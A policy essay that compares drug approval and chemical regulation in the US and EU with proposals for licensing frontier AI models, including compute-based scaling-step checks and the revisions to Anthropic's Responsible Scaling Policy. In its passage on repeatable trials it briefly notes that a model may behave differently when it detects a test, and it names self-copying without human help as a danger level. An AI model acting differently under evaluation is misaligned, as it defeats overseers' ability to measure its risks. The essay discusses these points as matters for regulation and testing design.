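Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, companies must report on progress every six months, and the agency can use a quicker procedure to withdraw a drug. In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA explained that "under way" normally means that patients have begun to enrol and the company has a credible completion date. Requiring the trial to start before approval puts pressure on the company while it is still seeking the FDA's decision.

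Practice since then has been mixed. In September 2025 the maker of Ocaliva, a liver drug, took it off the US market at the FDA's request, more than nine years after its accelerated approval. In July 2025, after patients had died of liver failure, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle disease. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. Shipments soon resumed for patients who could still walk, and in November the FDA limited the approval to them. Also in November, the agency's leaders announced a faster route to approval, the "plausible mechanism" pathway, for treatments tailored to very few patients. Draft guidance followed in February 2026.

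In *Adaptive Licensing*, Eichler, Oye and colleagues (2012) proposed a more thorough change. They object that an ordinary licence treats a drug as experimental one day and as fully tested the next. They would have a regulator first permit the drug for a small group of patients who have most to gain, collect data on them, and then widen, narrow or end the permission. The number of users would grow more gradually, and more of them would add to what is known about the drug. If the drug in the example, which kills one patient in 10,000, were first limited to 20,000 monitored users, about two would be expected to die, and the regulator might recognise the problem before the other 980,000 had taken it.

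Europe's medicines agency, where Eichler was senior medical officer, ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016. Companies submitted 62 proposals. The agency discussed 18 in depth, and seven went on to formal scientific advice. The pilot used only existing legal routes to a licence. Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016), in *"Adaptive Pathways" to Drug Authorisation*, argued that the approach would lower the standard of evidence for entry while relying on later studies that companies often fail to finish. The American record considerably strengthens that objection. Adaptive licensing works only if an authority can narrow a permission in practice, which gets harder as more patients and investors depend on the product.

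### A drug regulator for AI

In *Safe before Sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argues that governments should regulate the most capable AI models somewhat as the FDA regulates drugs and high-risk medical devices. Developers would have to pass approval gates and prove that their models are safe enough. The regulator would have direct access to the evidence, and independent experts would check it. Supervision would start during development and continue after release.

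One reason to require approval is that developers know most about their models. Approval can also involve officials earlier. The FDA's authority begins before the first human trial, whereas no official had to see Mythos Preview before Anthropic's staff began to use it. Approval also creates demand for better tests. Controlled drug trials became routine after 1962 largely because companies could not sell new drugs without them. AI developers today can publish whichever evaluations they like, and they would invest more in convincing ones if their income depended on the result.

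Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments, and list several ways in which it fits frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, nobody can put probabilities on many of the harms, the risks can spread to people who never used the model, and several companies may share in building and deploying it. Carpenter and Ezell remain open to approval regulation in the future, but think governments should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve testing methods.

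Their last condition matters most. In 1962 Congress could demand controlled trials because scientists had already developed them and broadly agreed on what such trials proved. No comparable test can establish that a language model is safe. An agency that had to approve models tomorrow would either refuse nearly all of them or accept evidence it knew was weak.

**Defined uses.** The FDA can judge a drug because it approves it for particular diseases. Severe nausea may be acceptable in a treatment for cancer but not in one for headaches. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses. The comparison still partly holds, because doctors may also prescribe drugs for other purposes. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimate that they do so in about a fifth of cases. But the patient still needs a prescription from a doctor, who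 can lose their licence. Anthropic, a private company, similarly vets organisations for its Mythos models. For models available to anyone, an agency would do better to examine specified dangers, such as hacking, than to try to approve uses.

**Repeatable trials.** AI has a limited advantage over drugs here, because testers can copy a model and run the same experiment 10,000 times without hurting anyone. If nothing goes wrong, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.03%, compared with 39% after a drug trial with six unharmed volunteers. But the figure holds only for inputs like the ones they tried, and attackers look for different ones. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Developers also keep changing their models, whereas a pill stays the same after approval, and a later version of a model can be much more capable,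 as with Mythos Preview. A licence would have to define how much a developer may change a model before needing a new licence, much as the drug trial guideline requires an amendment for changes outside the approved plan.

An AI model that runs only on its developer's computers can be withdrawn faster than any drug. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone on a government order, whereas the drug Makena stayed on sale for about four years after its trial had failed. An authority could therefore allow a few vetted users to use such a model, watch what they do with it, and widen or narrow access, roughly as Eichler and colleagues proposed for drugs. It would still need the legal power to act quickly and officials willing to take access away from paying customers.

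None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, the parameters that anyone can then download and run. The regulator can forbid further distribution, but it cannot recall existing copies, and users can remove their safeguards. Elevidys is a closer comparison than Makena because it is a gene therapy, which a patient cannot stop taking after receiving it. For open weights, a regulator using adaptive licensing could widen access but never effectively narrow it. The demanding tests would have to come before publication, and if they missed something, the only defence left would be to protect the people and systems the model could harm.

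## Chemicals: duties that grow with tonnage, and notice before manufacture

Companies sell tens of thousands of industrial chemicals, and no agency could put each one through the years of trials that a new drug needs. Lawmakers must therefore decide how much scrutiny to give a chemical before anyone knows how dangerous it is. The European Union requires more testing as a company makes more tonnes of a chemical. The United States requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical, and in 2016 Congress changed what happens if the agency does not respond.

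### The European tonnage bands

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, has an article headed "No data, no market". A company that wants to make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year must first register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply information about its hazards. Labcorp's *Understanding Annexes VII-X* lists four tonnage bands, each with its own annex of tests. HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, explains that a company in a higher band also needs the data for the lower ones.

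| Tonnes a year | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties such as flammability; skin and eye irritation; allergy; mutations in bacteria; a single dose in animals; effects on water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | Repeated doses in animals for 28 days; a first screening for effects on reproduction; more mutation tests; effects on fish; a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | Repeated doses for 90 days; harm to unborn animals; long-term effects on fish and water fleas; build-up in fish |
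| 1,000 or more | A full study of fertility and offspring; harm to unborn animals of a second species; long-term effects on soil life; sometimes a cancer study |

For the two lower tonnage bands, a company must have the test results when it registers. For the two higher bands, it submits testing proposals, and ECHA decides which tests it should carry out. This reduces animal testing, because several companies might otherwise repeat the same study. A company can also often replace a test with data on a similar substance.

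ECHA has three weeks to check that a registration is complete. It does not judge the quality of the data at this stage, and a company that hears nothing in that time may start production. Officials later examine a sample of registrations in depth and have often found gaps. "No data, no market" therefore works as a notification with a short waiting period, and ECHA does not have to find a substance safe before it goes on sale.

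### One substance, from half a tonne to 1,200 tonnes

Suppose a company invents an additive that makes glue dry faster, and sales grow roughly threefold a year once customers discover it.

| Year | Output (tonnes) | New duty under REACH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | No registration |
| 2 | 3 | Registration with the first set of tests, before output reaches 1 tonne |
| 3 | 12 | Second set of tests and a safety report, on reaching 10 tonnes |
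| 4 | 40 | None |
| 5 | 130 | Proposals for the third set of tests, on reaching 100 tonnes |
| 6 | 400 | None |
| 7 | 1,200 | Proposals for the fourth set of tests, on reaching 1,000 tonnes |

The first duty applies before the company reaches the first threshold, so to sell three tonnes in the second year, it has to order tests while it is still making half a tonne. The later duties apply when the company reaches the next threshold. It must then immediately tell ECHA what further information it needs, but it can keep producing while laboratories do the work.

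At this rate of growth, the test results may always lag behind production. ECHA has 180 days to draft a decision on the proposals from year 5, national authorities can ask for changes, and a 90-day study on rats takes about a year with preparation and analysis. The company may therefore be making 1,200 tonnes by the time it gets the results of the tests required at 100 tonnes. If the additive damages unborn children in a way that the small screening study missed, customers will have used several hundred tonnes of it by then.

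The thresholds are round numbers, and the additive's properties don't change at 100 tonnes. People's exposure grows roughly in proportion to output, so a slightly misplaced threshold does little harm, but REACH was not designed for a risk that appears abruptly.

### When the agency stays silent

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 requires notice before manufacture and does not use tonnage bands. A company must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it first makes or imports a chemical that is not on the TSCA inventory, the official list of chemicals in commerce. The notice describes the chemical's structure, intended uses, planned volume and likely worker exposure. The company must include any test results it has, but the law doesn't require a minimum set of tests, and most notices have contained no toxicity tests. EPA's scientists therefore often have to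 infer a chemical's hazards from those of chemicals with a similar structure.

Under the 1976 law, the company could start manufacturing if EPA did nothing within 90 days, or 180 if the agency extended the review. The company then reported that production had begun, and EPA added the chemical to the inventory. Other companies could then make it, normally without filing a notice. To stop or restrict a chemical, EPA had to find grounds for concern before the review period ended, often without data. Drug companies had a similar default until 1962.

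Companies had submitted 40,151 premanufacture notices since 1979, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. EPA negotiated 1,729 consent orders, which set conditions for the company, and issued 1,557 rules restricting new uses of chemicals that had no such order. Companies withdrew 2,082 notices because they expected the agency to act. Together these come to about 13% of the notices.

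Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, testified in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026) that 80% of new chemicals had entered commerce between 1976 and 2016 without a formal safety review. In some cases EPA was reasonably confident that the chemical was safe, and in others the 90 days ran out. The statistics count both the same way, and nobody can tell from the record whether officials examined a chemical and found no problem or never got to it. This is a serious defect of a system that treats the agency's silence as permission.

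In 2016 Congress amended the law almost unanimously and in effect turned the notification into a licence, although the law still uses the word "notice". EPA must now make one of five findings about every notice, such as that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", that it may present one, or that there is too little information to judge. The company cannot begin until EPA has made its finding and, unless the finding is "not likely", issued an order or other restriction. If EPA misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

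Restrictions have since become normal. At the same hearing, Richard Engler, a former EPA official who testified for a group of chemical companies, said that EPA now restricts 85 to 90% of new chemicals. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (June 2026) counts only 13 "not likely" findings so far that year, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms.

The delays are long. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports that on 28 May EPA was reviewing 453 new chemicals, of which 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had been waiting for more than a year. The council is an industry lobby, but Beveridge & Diamond also found a large backlog. Its count, which includes other kinds of submission, was 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, EPA completed 135 cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 165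 the year before. At the 2025 pace, it would need more than three years to review the 453 chemicals even if companies submitted no more notices.

Both sides agree that EPA has too few people. Freedhoff said that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left within a year and that it had never had the resources to meet its deadlines for chemicals. Engler put more blame on vague terms in the statute, such as "reasonably foreseen" uses, and said EPA imposes restrictions even where companies have shown by calculation that harmful exposure is extremely unlikely.

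Before the 2016 law, an overworked agency let chemicals through unexamined, whereas now it delays harmless ones, including some that would have replaced something worse. Engler said many of his group's members had given up on the American market and registered their products in Europe, Canada or Asia instead. For an abrupt risk, making companies wait for a decision by default is clearly safer, because delaying a chemical does less damage than discovering its harm after it is in use. But, as with drugs, the legislature then has to pay for enough reviewers, or companies will press it to restore the old default.

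### Small volumes and new uses

A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for a low-volume exemption instead of filing a full notice. EPA's review should take 30 days. In return, the company may make the chemical only in the ways it described and sell it only for the purposes it described, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. EPA does not add the chemical to the inventory, so other companies gain no right to make it.

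The exemption would suit the glue additive at first. In year 1 the company could apply with whatever data it had and grow to ten tonnes under the same permission. To make 12 tonnes in year 3, it would need to file a premanufacture notice early enough to get an answer by then. If its chemical were delayed like the 307 that had been waiting for more than a year, the company would have to hold output at ten tonnes. The European company in the same position could expand and do the tests afterwards.

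EPA also changed the exemption in December 2024. Previously, a company could start manufacturing if EPA had not responded within 30 days, but now it has to wait for approval. The new rules exclude from the exemption PFAS, a large group of very long-lasting chemicals, and other substances that persist, build up in living things and are toxic. Environmental groups have challenged the rules in a federal appeals court.

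Most consent orders bind only the company that signed them. Suppose EPA approves a solvent for use in sealed machines, and a second company then wants to sell it in a spray for cleaning ovens. Once the solvent is on the inventory, the second company would not have to ask anyone. EPA can prevent this with a significant new use rule, which names the uses it has not reviewed. Any company that wants to begin one of those uses must give EPA 90 days' notice, and EPA reviews the chemical again for that use.

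Such a rule can also treat a larger quantity as a new use. For instance, EPA may allow a chemical up to a stated total volume and require a toxicity test before anyone exceeds it. This resembles a scaling step, but EPA can choose the volume for each chemical after looking at its hazards. The test requirement also applies before the company expands, unlike the upper REACH thresholds.

EPA published 64 final and 56 proposed rules of this kind in the first half of 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond. Companies rarely ask to go beyond them. EPA's statistics show 46 notices of a significant new use in fiscal years 2010 to 2015, compared with 3,701 premanufacture notices. Some companies presumably didn't need the restricted use, and others may have thought the review too slow or the restriction bad for sales. As an example of the drawbacks, Senator Curtis told the hearing that some aircraft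 have to carry a chemical in the cargo hold that is worse for the environment than the one EPA allows in the passenger cabin.

A similar rule for AI could, for example, require a new review before anyone used a model to run industrial equipment. But an authority could hardly enforce the rule once people had downloaded the model.

### The dispute over the American standard

Committees in both chambers of Congress drafted changes to TSCA in early 2026. The Senate draft focused on new chemicals, while Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) describes the House draft as broader. The Senate draft would give familiar types of chemical faster reviews than novel ones. It would also create a "stewardship" route that authorises a chemical only for stated uses, under an enforceable plan that binds everyone in the supply chain.

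The most important dispute was over the standard of proof. The draft would have let EPA restrict a new chemical only if it was "more likely than not" to present an unreasonable risk. Senator Padilla objected that EPA could then do nothing about a chemical with a 45% chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Engler, who had suggested the wording, replied that EPA in practice demands about 99% confidence that a chemical is safe, and that the law should say how much certainty is enough.

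Senator Whitehouse warned that if officials have to meet the standard early in a review, they may fail for lack of data, even on chemicals that are dangerous. Freedhoff agreed that this could happen. A new chemical has no track record, and EPA may not yet be allowed to demand a test that would show the danger. The same standard would be even harder to meet for an AI model that a company has not finished training. The standard also ignores how bad the harm would be, even though a 10% chance of a catastrophe can justify more caution than a 60% chance of a rash.

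Freedhoff also feared that parts of the draft would bring back the 1976 rule, which let a chemical go on sale if EPA failed to act. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) disputes this and finds that only the stewardship route would allow it. The firm employs Engler, so it was not neutral, but even on its reading, chemicals on that route could go on sale without EPA acting.

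Neither draft had become a bill by the end of June. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, report that Congress then postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached and merely extended EPA's fee authority until 11 December 2026. The fees pay for about a quarter of the new chemicals programme. Democrats won both chambers in November. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the fees could be renewed before the new Congress meets, but considers larger changes unlikely.

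### Tonnage does not measure toxicity

The main criticism of the European bands is that they are based on tonnage rather than toxicity. Suppose one company makes 900 kilograms a year of a substance that harms a person at a dose of one milligram, and another makes 1,000 tonnes a year of a substance that harms a person at ten grams. The first company produces 900 million harmful doses a year and does not have to register, while the second produces 100 million and needs the full set of tests.

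The bands also apply to each company separately. If five companies each make 900 kilograms of the same substance, 4.5 tonnes of it reach the market without any registration. People are also exposed to many substances at once. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reports that a group of chemists wants regulators to apply a "mixture allocation factor", because each chemical may stay within its own safe limit while the mixture exceeds what people or wildlife can tolerate. The factor would in effect reserve part of the safe total for other chemicals in the environment.

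Defenders of tonnage thresholds can reply that toxicity cannot trigger toxicity tests, because nobody knows it until the tests are done. A company does know how much it plans to make, and an inspector can check the figure against invoices. Tonnage also roughly indicates how many people will be exposed to a substance and how much its maker can afford. A company that sells two tonnes a year at €30 a kilogram takes in €60,000, while a full reproduction study can cost several times that. If the law required the study, the company would probably drop the substance, whether or not it was dangerous.

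These are good reasons to use tonnage as a first filter, but weaker reasons to rely on it alone, which the European Union does not do. Companies must submit all the relevant information they have, as ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) emphasises, including results that their tonnage band does not require. A worrying result in a cheap test can also trigger further tests before the tonnage would require them.

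REACH took hazard as well as tonnage into account when it brought in chemicals already on the market. Companies making 1,000 tonnes or more had to register by November 2010, while most makers of small amounts had until 2018. But the 2010 deadline also applied to known carcinogens, and to substances known to damage genes or reproduction, from one tonne upwards, according to the Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance's *What applies after 31.5.2018*. For the remaining old substances below ten tonnes, the full first set of tests is required only if there are warning signs, such as a computer prediction that the substance causes cancer. Without such signs, the company needs to test only physical and chemical properties, according to reachonline.eu's *Annex VII*.

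The strongest correction to tonnage thresholds is the European Union's power to ban or restrict a substance in any quantity, or to place it on a list of substances that nobody may use without authorisation. But someone must first find out that the substance is dangerous. An unrecognised poison made in small amounts may therefore escape the ban as well as the tests. Proposals that use training compute as a stand-in for risk have much the same gap, since a small model may be dangerous in a way that nobody has looked for.

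The European Commission promised in 2020 to amend REACH so that authorities could identify every carcinogen regardless of volume. It has not done so, and the Brussels Times reported in August 2026 that no major changes to REACH were expected in the near future. In June, the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026) announced a deal that instead simplifies the rules for labels, cosmetics and fertilisers.

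American law avoids part of the problem because EPA reviews every new chemical, even one made by the kilogram. The law's weakness is that it doesn't require tests, so EPA has to reach a conclusion about each chemical with whatever data it can find. A European authority gets standard data on substances above a tonne, but may never read the data.

### Nanomaterials: a danger that depends on size

Both systems originally identified a substance by its chemical composition. This works badly for nanomaterials, whose particles measure roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) in at least one direction. A company can create a new hazard by changing the size or shape of the particles, even if the formula and tonnage stay the same. Gold in a ring is yellow and inert, but gold particles of a few nanometres can look red in water and speed up chemical reactions. Graphite is fairly harmless,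 but long, stiff carbon nanotubes, which are also made of carbon, have caused inflammation in mice like that caused by asbestos.

Part of the reason is that reactions take place at the surface, and smaller particles have more surface per gram. A gram of round particles with diameter d and density ρ has a total surface area of 6/(ρd). For titanium dioxide, a white pigment, that is about 0.14 square metres at a diameter of 10 micrometres, 14 at 100 nanometres and 140 at 10 nanometres. The area grows smoothly as the particles shrink, with no jump at 100 nanometres. Some other properties, such as colour or the ability to enter a cell, can change much more sharply, but at different sizes for different materials, so the limit of 100 nanometres is a convention.

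The European Union amended the annexes of REACH in Regulation 2018/1881, which has applied since January 2020. A substance has a "nanoform" if at least half of its particles, by number, are in the nanoscale size range. Companies must now describe the size, shape, surface area and coating of each nanoform, or of a group of similar ones, and show that their safety data apply to it. For nanoforms, the first animal test normally uses inhalation, since people are more likely to breathe in fine dust than to swallow it. Companies can also no longer skip tests on aquatic life just because the material does not dissolve.

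The tonnage thresholds stayed the same, but they count all forms of a substance together. A company that makes 1,000 tonnes of ordinary titanium dioxide and 200 kilograms of a nanoform needs the top band's data for both. A company that makes only the 200 kilograms of nanoform does not have to register. The change therefore closed the gap for large producers but not for small specialised ones, even though many nanomaterials are sold in small amounts.

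The United States had a different gap. EPA does not treat the nanoscale version of a listed chemical as new, because its molecules are the same, so companies do not have to file a premanufacture notice. In 2017 the agency issued a reporting rule for nanomaterials that have new properties because of their size. Companies had to report existing ones once, and must normally report a new one 135 days before they make it. They have to state what they know about its production, uses and hazards, but they need not do any tests or wait for approval. The rule gives EPA early information, and the agency can use its other powers if it sees a problem.

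The two definitions can lead to opposite results, so a seemingly technical choice between counting particles and weighing them can determine whether a material has to be reported. If a powder has one particle of 10 nanometres for every particle of 1,000 nanometres, half its particles are small enough to make it a nanoform in Europe. But each large particle weighs as much as a million small ones, so the powder falls outside the American rule, which excludes powders with less than 1% of their weight in the size range.

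EPA also had to decide when a modified nanomaterial counts as a new one. A different shape or coating is enough. A change in size counts only if the company altered its process and both the average size and another property, such as surface area, shifted by more than seven standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how much repeated measurements vary, so ordinary fluctuations do not make a material new.

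A licence for AI models would need a similar definition. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the success rate in the simulated network attack rose from three in ten with the first to six in ten with the second. With ten attempts, the standard deviation of the first result is about 14 percentage points, so the 30-point gain is only about two standard deviations. It would not count under EPA's rule, which requires more than seven. The testers would need about 115 attempts per version for the same gain to pass that threshold, and they would not know beforehand how large a gain to look for.

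## Proposals that tie checks to scaling steps

Some AI developers and researchers have proposed a rule for training compute that resembles the EPA's volume limits on new chemicals. Each time compute grows by a set factor, called a scaling step, the developer would have to test the model, notify an authority, or pause training until someone approves the next step.

If a check is required each time training compute quadruples from 10²⁶ FLOP, checks occur at 4 × 10²⁶, 1.6 × 10²⁷ and 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4's training compute would have exceeded the first threshold. The steps are multiples rather than fixed amounts because an extra 10²⁶ FLOP would transform a small model but hardly change a very large one.

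A single threshold no longer distinguishes between leading models once they are all above it. Scaling steps keep triggering new checks as models grow, and nobody has to know beforehand where the danger begins, much as with the dose steps in a drug trial.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The best-known example is a company's promise rather than a law. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models of the time were at level 2, which meant they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

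Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is roughly the compute a developer would have needed without any improvement in methods. If new methods are twice as efficient, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁶.

The company also wanted a safety margin, so it designed its tests to give a warning early, ideally when the model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. In the worst case, the warning sign would appear just after a check and go unnoticed until the next one, after a fourfold rise in effective compute. Compute could then rise by a further 6/4, or 1.5 times, before the model became dangerous, so training could continue up to that point while the testers worked.

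If a test gave a warning and the protections for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to its parameters and consider deleting them. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Three years of revisions removed most of this:

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024 and 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
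|---|---|---|---|
| Step in effective compute | Fourfold | Fourfold | None |
| Calendar interval | 3 months | 6 months | A risk report every 3 to 6 months |
| Safety margin | Sixfold | An informal estimate | No set figure |
| If protections are not ready | Pause | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations |

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the October 2024 changes. Testing every three months had led staff to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a margin should be.

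Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used the fourfold step to decide which models needed a full assessment. Anthropic then had to show that the model was far enough below each danger threshold, or treat the model as having crossed that threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, as a licence does. But the policy had no threshold for hacking, which it listed only as an ability to keep under review. A fourfold step could have prompted tests of Mythos Preview, but no hacking result would have required the company to take any particular action.

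Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day the company's staff began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, its list of dangerous abilities, and an official responsible for the policy. It added outside review of some risk reports and a requirement to publish an assessment within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significant extra risk.

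Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. It now promises to delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If every competitor with such a model takes strong precautions, Anthropic promises to match them. In other cases it decides for itself. It justifies the change by arguing that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

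That argument is reasonable, but it means that a voluntary scaling step lasts only as long as the company thinks it can keep to it. Anthropic itself concludes that third parties should probably judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. The retreat also matters outside the company because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, policies of this kind have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

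### Licences and first filters

A legislature could require a licence for a scaling step. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments need safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting, and enforcement powers, possibly including licences to release such models or even to develop them. They worry that dangerous abilities can arrive unexpectedly and that a model is hard to control once it has spread. They mention a compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, as a simple way to define which models the law covers. They also warn that regulation could slow useful work and that established companies might capture the regulator.

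Their proposal does not depend on scaling steps but could be combined with them. A licence could permit training up to a stated amount of compute and require the developer to apply again before going further. The official would then have to decide whether to allow a model that does not exist yet, based on tests of a smaller one, whose failures are weak evidence about its successor. The licence would work better if it set conditions the official could check in advance, such as good security and a plan to test the model partway through training.

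Both LawAI and Heim and Koessler give compute a smaller role, as a first filter before testing. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. At a dollar an hour for each Nvidia A100 chip, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $89 million even if every chip ran at full speed. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the developer has to run some tests but may still train it.

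### How many checks fall inside a change

Suppose that checks happen each time effective compute grows by a factor of r, and that compute grows by a factor of k between the first sign of a danger that a test could detect and the point where the model can do serious harm. On a logarithmic scale, the checks are ln r apart and this interval is ln k long, so at least ln k / ln r checks, rounded down, must fall within it.

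With r = 4 and k = 10, the ratio is 1.66, so one check is certain. If the change is equally likely to begin anywhere between two checks, there is a 66% chance of a second. With k = 3, the ratio is 0.79, so under the same assumption there is a 79% chance of one check.

Other companies have chosen different steps. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) planned tests at every twofold rise in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for every sixfold rise. They guarantee these numbers of checks:

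| Step | Danger develops over a factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fourfold | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sixfold | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A regulator needs a step no larger than k to guarantee one check, and no larger than the square root of k to guarantee two. Nobody knows k beforehand. In the small models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, individual skills appeared within less than 1% of a training run, which makes k barely larger than 1 if the run was well under way. No practical step would reliably catch such a change. Scaling steps are more promising for a danger that combines many skills, because the model probably learns some of them earlier than others.

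A guaranteed check may also come too early to be useful. If it falls just after the first sign of the change, the testers may see a slight improvement and dismiss it. Two checks during the change would let them see a trend.

### How long a step lasts

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, an r-fold step takes 12 × ln r / ln g months. Epoch AI puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues cite a two- to sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. At these rates, effective compute grows tenfold to thirtyfold a year, so a fourfold step takes 7.2 months at the lower rate and 4.9 months at the higher one.

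Progress may have sped up further. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, got access to confidential data at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that capabilities are improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

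METR measured capability, and nobody has published a matching figure for effective compute. But if each tenfold rise in effective compute adds about the same amount of capability, then capability progressing twice as fast would mean effective compute growing a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold.

Testing takes up part of each step. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month interval suggests that a thorough assessment needs much of that time, so the next table assumes two months. The table covers a danger that develops over a tenfold increase in scale, with a check at each fourfold increase. It assumes the worst timing, in which the danger starts to develop just after a check. The next check then comes after a fourfold increase, leaving a further 2.5-fold increase before the danger is fully developed.

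| Growth in effective compute a year | Length of a fourfold step | From the check to serious danger | Left after two months of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 7.2 months | 4.8 months | 2.8 months |
| Thirtyfold | 4.9 months | 3.2 months | 1.2 months |
| Hundredfold | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | 0.4 months |

An authority that received the test results 0.4 months before the model became dangerous would have about twelve days to read them, issue an order and make sure the company obeyed. If the thirtyfold pace doubled, the results would arrive nearly two weeks after the model had become dangerous.

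These figures are based on steady growth, but growth comes in bursts, one training run at a time. Suppose a company trains a model with ten times the effective compute of its last one, in a run of 100 days at a constant rate. The new model passes the old one's effective compute on day 10 and reaches four times that level on day 40, when the check is due. Under Anthropic's original margin, a danger that first showed signs just after day 10 would become serious at six times that level, on day 60, leaving the testers 20 days. To give them two months, the company would have to pause training, which would leave expensive chips idle or send them to other projects. If a law requires a check but not a pause, the model may therefore have grown well past the version tested by the time the report is finished.

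A fixed calendar interval allows more scaling between checks when progress speeds up. In six months, effective compute rises 3.2-fold if it grows tenfold a year, 5.5-fold if it grows thirtyfold and tenfold if it grows a hundredfold. Anthropic's current interval of three to six months is thus about as strict as its old fourfold step, but it becomes less strict as research accelerates. Checks tied to scaling steps instead become more frequent, until the testers cannot keep up. A legislator could require a check after a set time or a set amount of scaling, whichever comes first, as Anthropic did until 2026, and make the developer wait if the tests are late.

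A law that counted raw compute would produce fewer checks than one that counted effective compute. If raw compute grows fivefold a year, a check at every fourfold increase would come about every ten months. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, a danger that develops over a tenfold increase in it takes about eight months. Raw compute only triples in that time, so there might be no check. But effective compute is much harder to write into a statute. Officials can verify raw compute against chip records, whereas measuring effective compute requires a comparison with older methods, and developers keep their methods secret.

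### Objections to compute as a trigger

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the broadest criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments chose their thresholds without good scientific support. Small recent models often outperform large older ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) outperformed Falcon 180B (2023) with about a fifth of the training compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token.

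This is a strong argument against using a fixed amount of compute as a measure of danger, but a weaker one against using compute to decide which models to test first. Falcon was no longer at the frontier when Llama 3 overtook it, and an ability that no model has had before is more likely to appear in one of the largest new models than in a small one. Scaling steps also avoid part of the objection because they compare a developer's new model with its last tested one, so nobody has to defend a particular threshold such as 10²⁶ operations.

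Hooker suggests an index that combines compute with other signs of risk, and thresholds that move with the field, for instance by covering a top percentage of the models released each year. A percentage threshold would not go out of date, but it would cover some models even in a year when all were harmless, and it would miss some in a year when most were dangerous.

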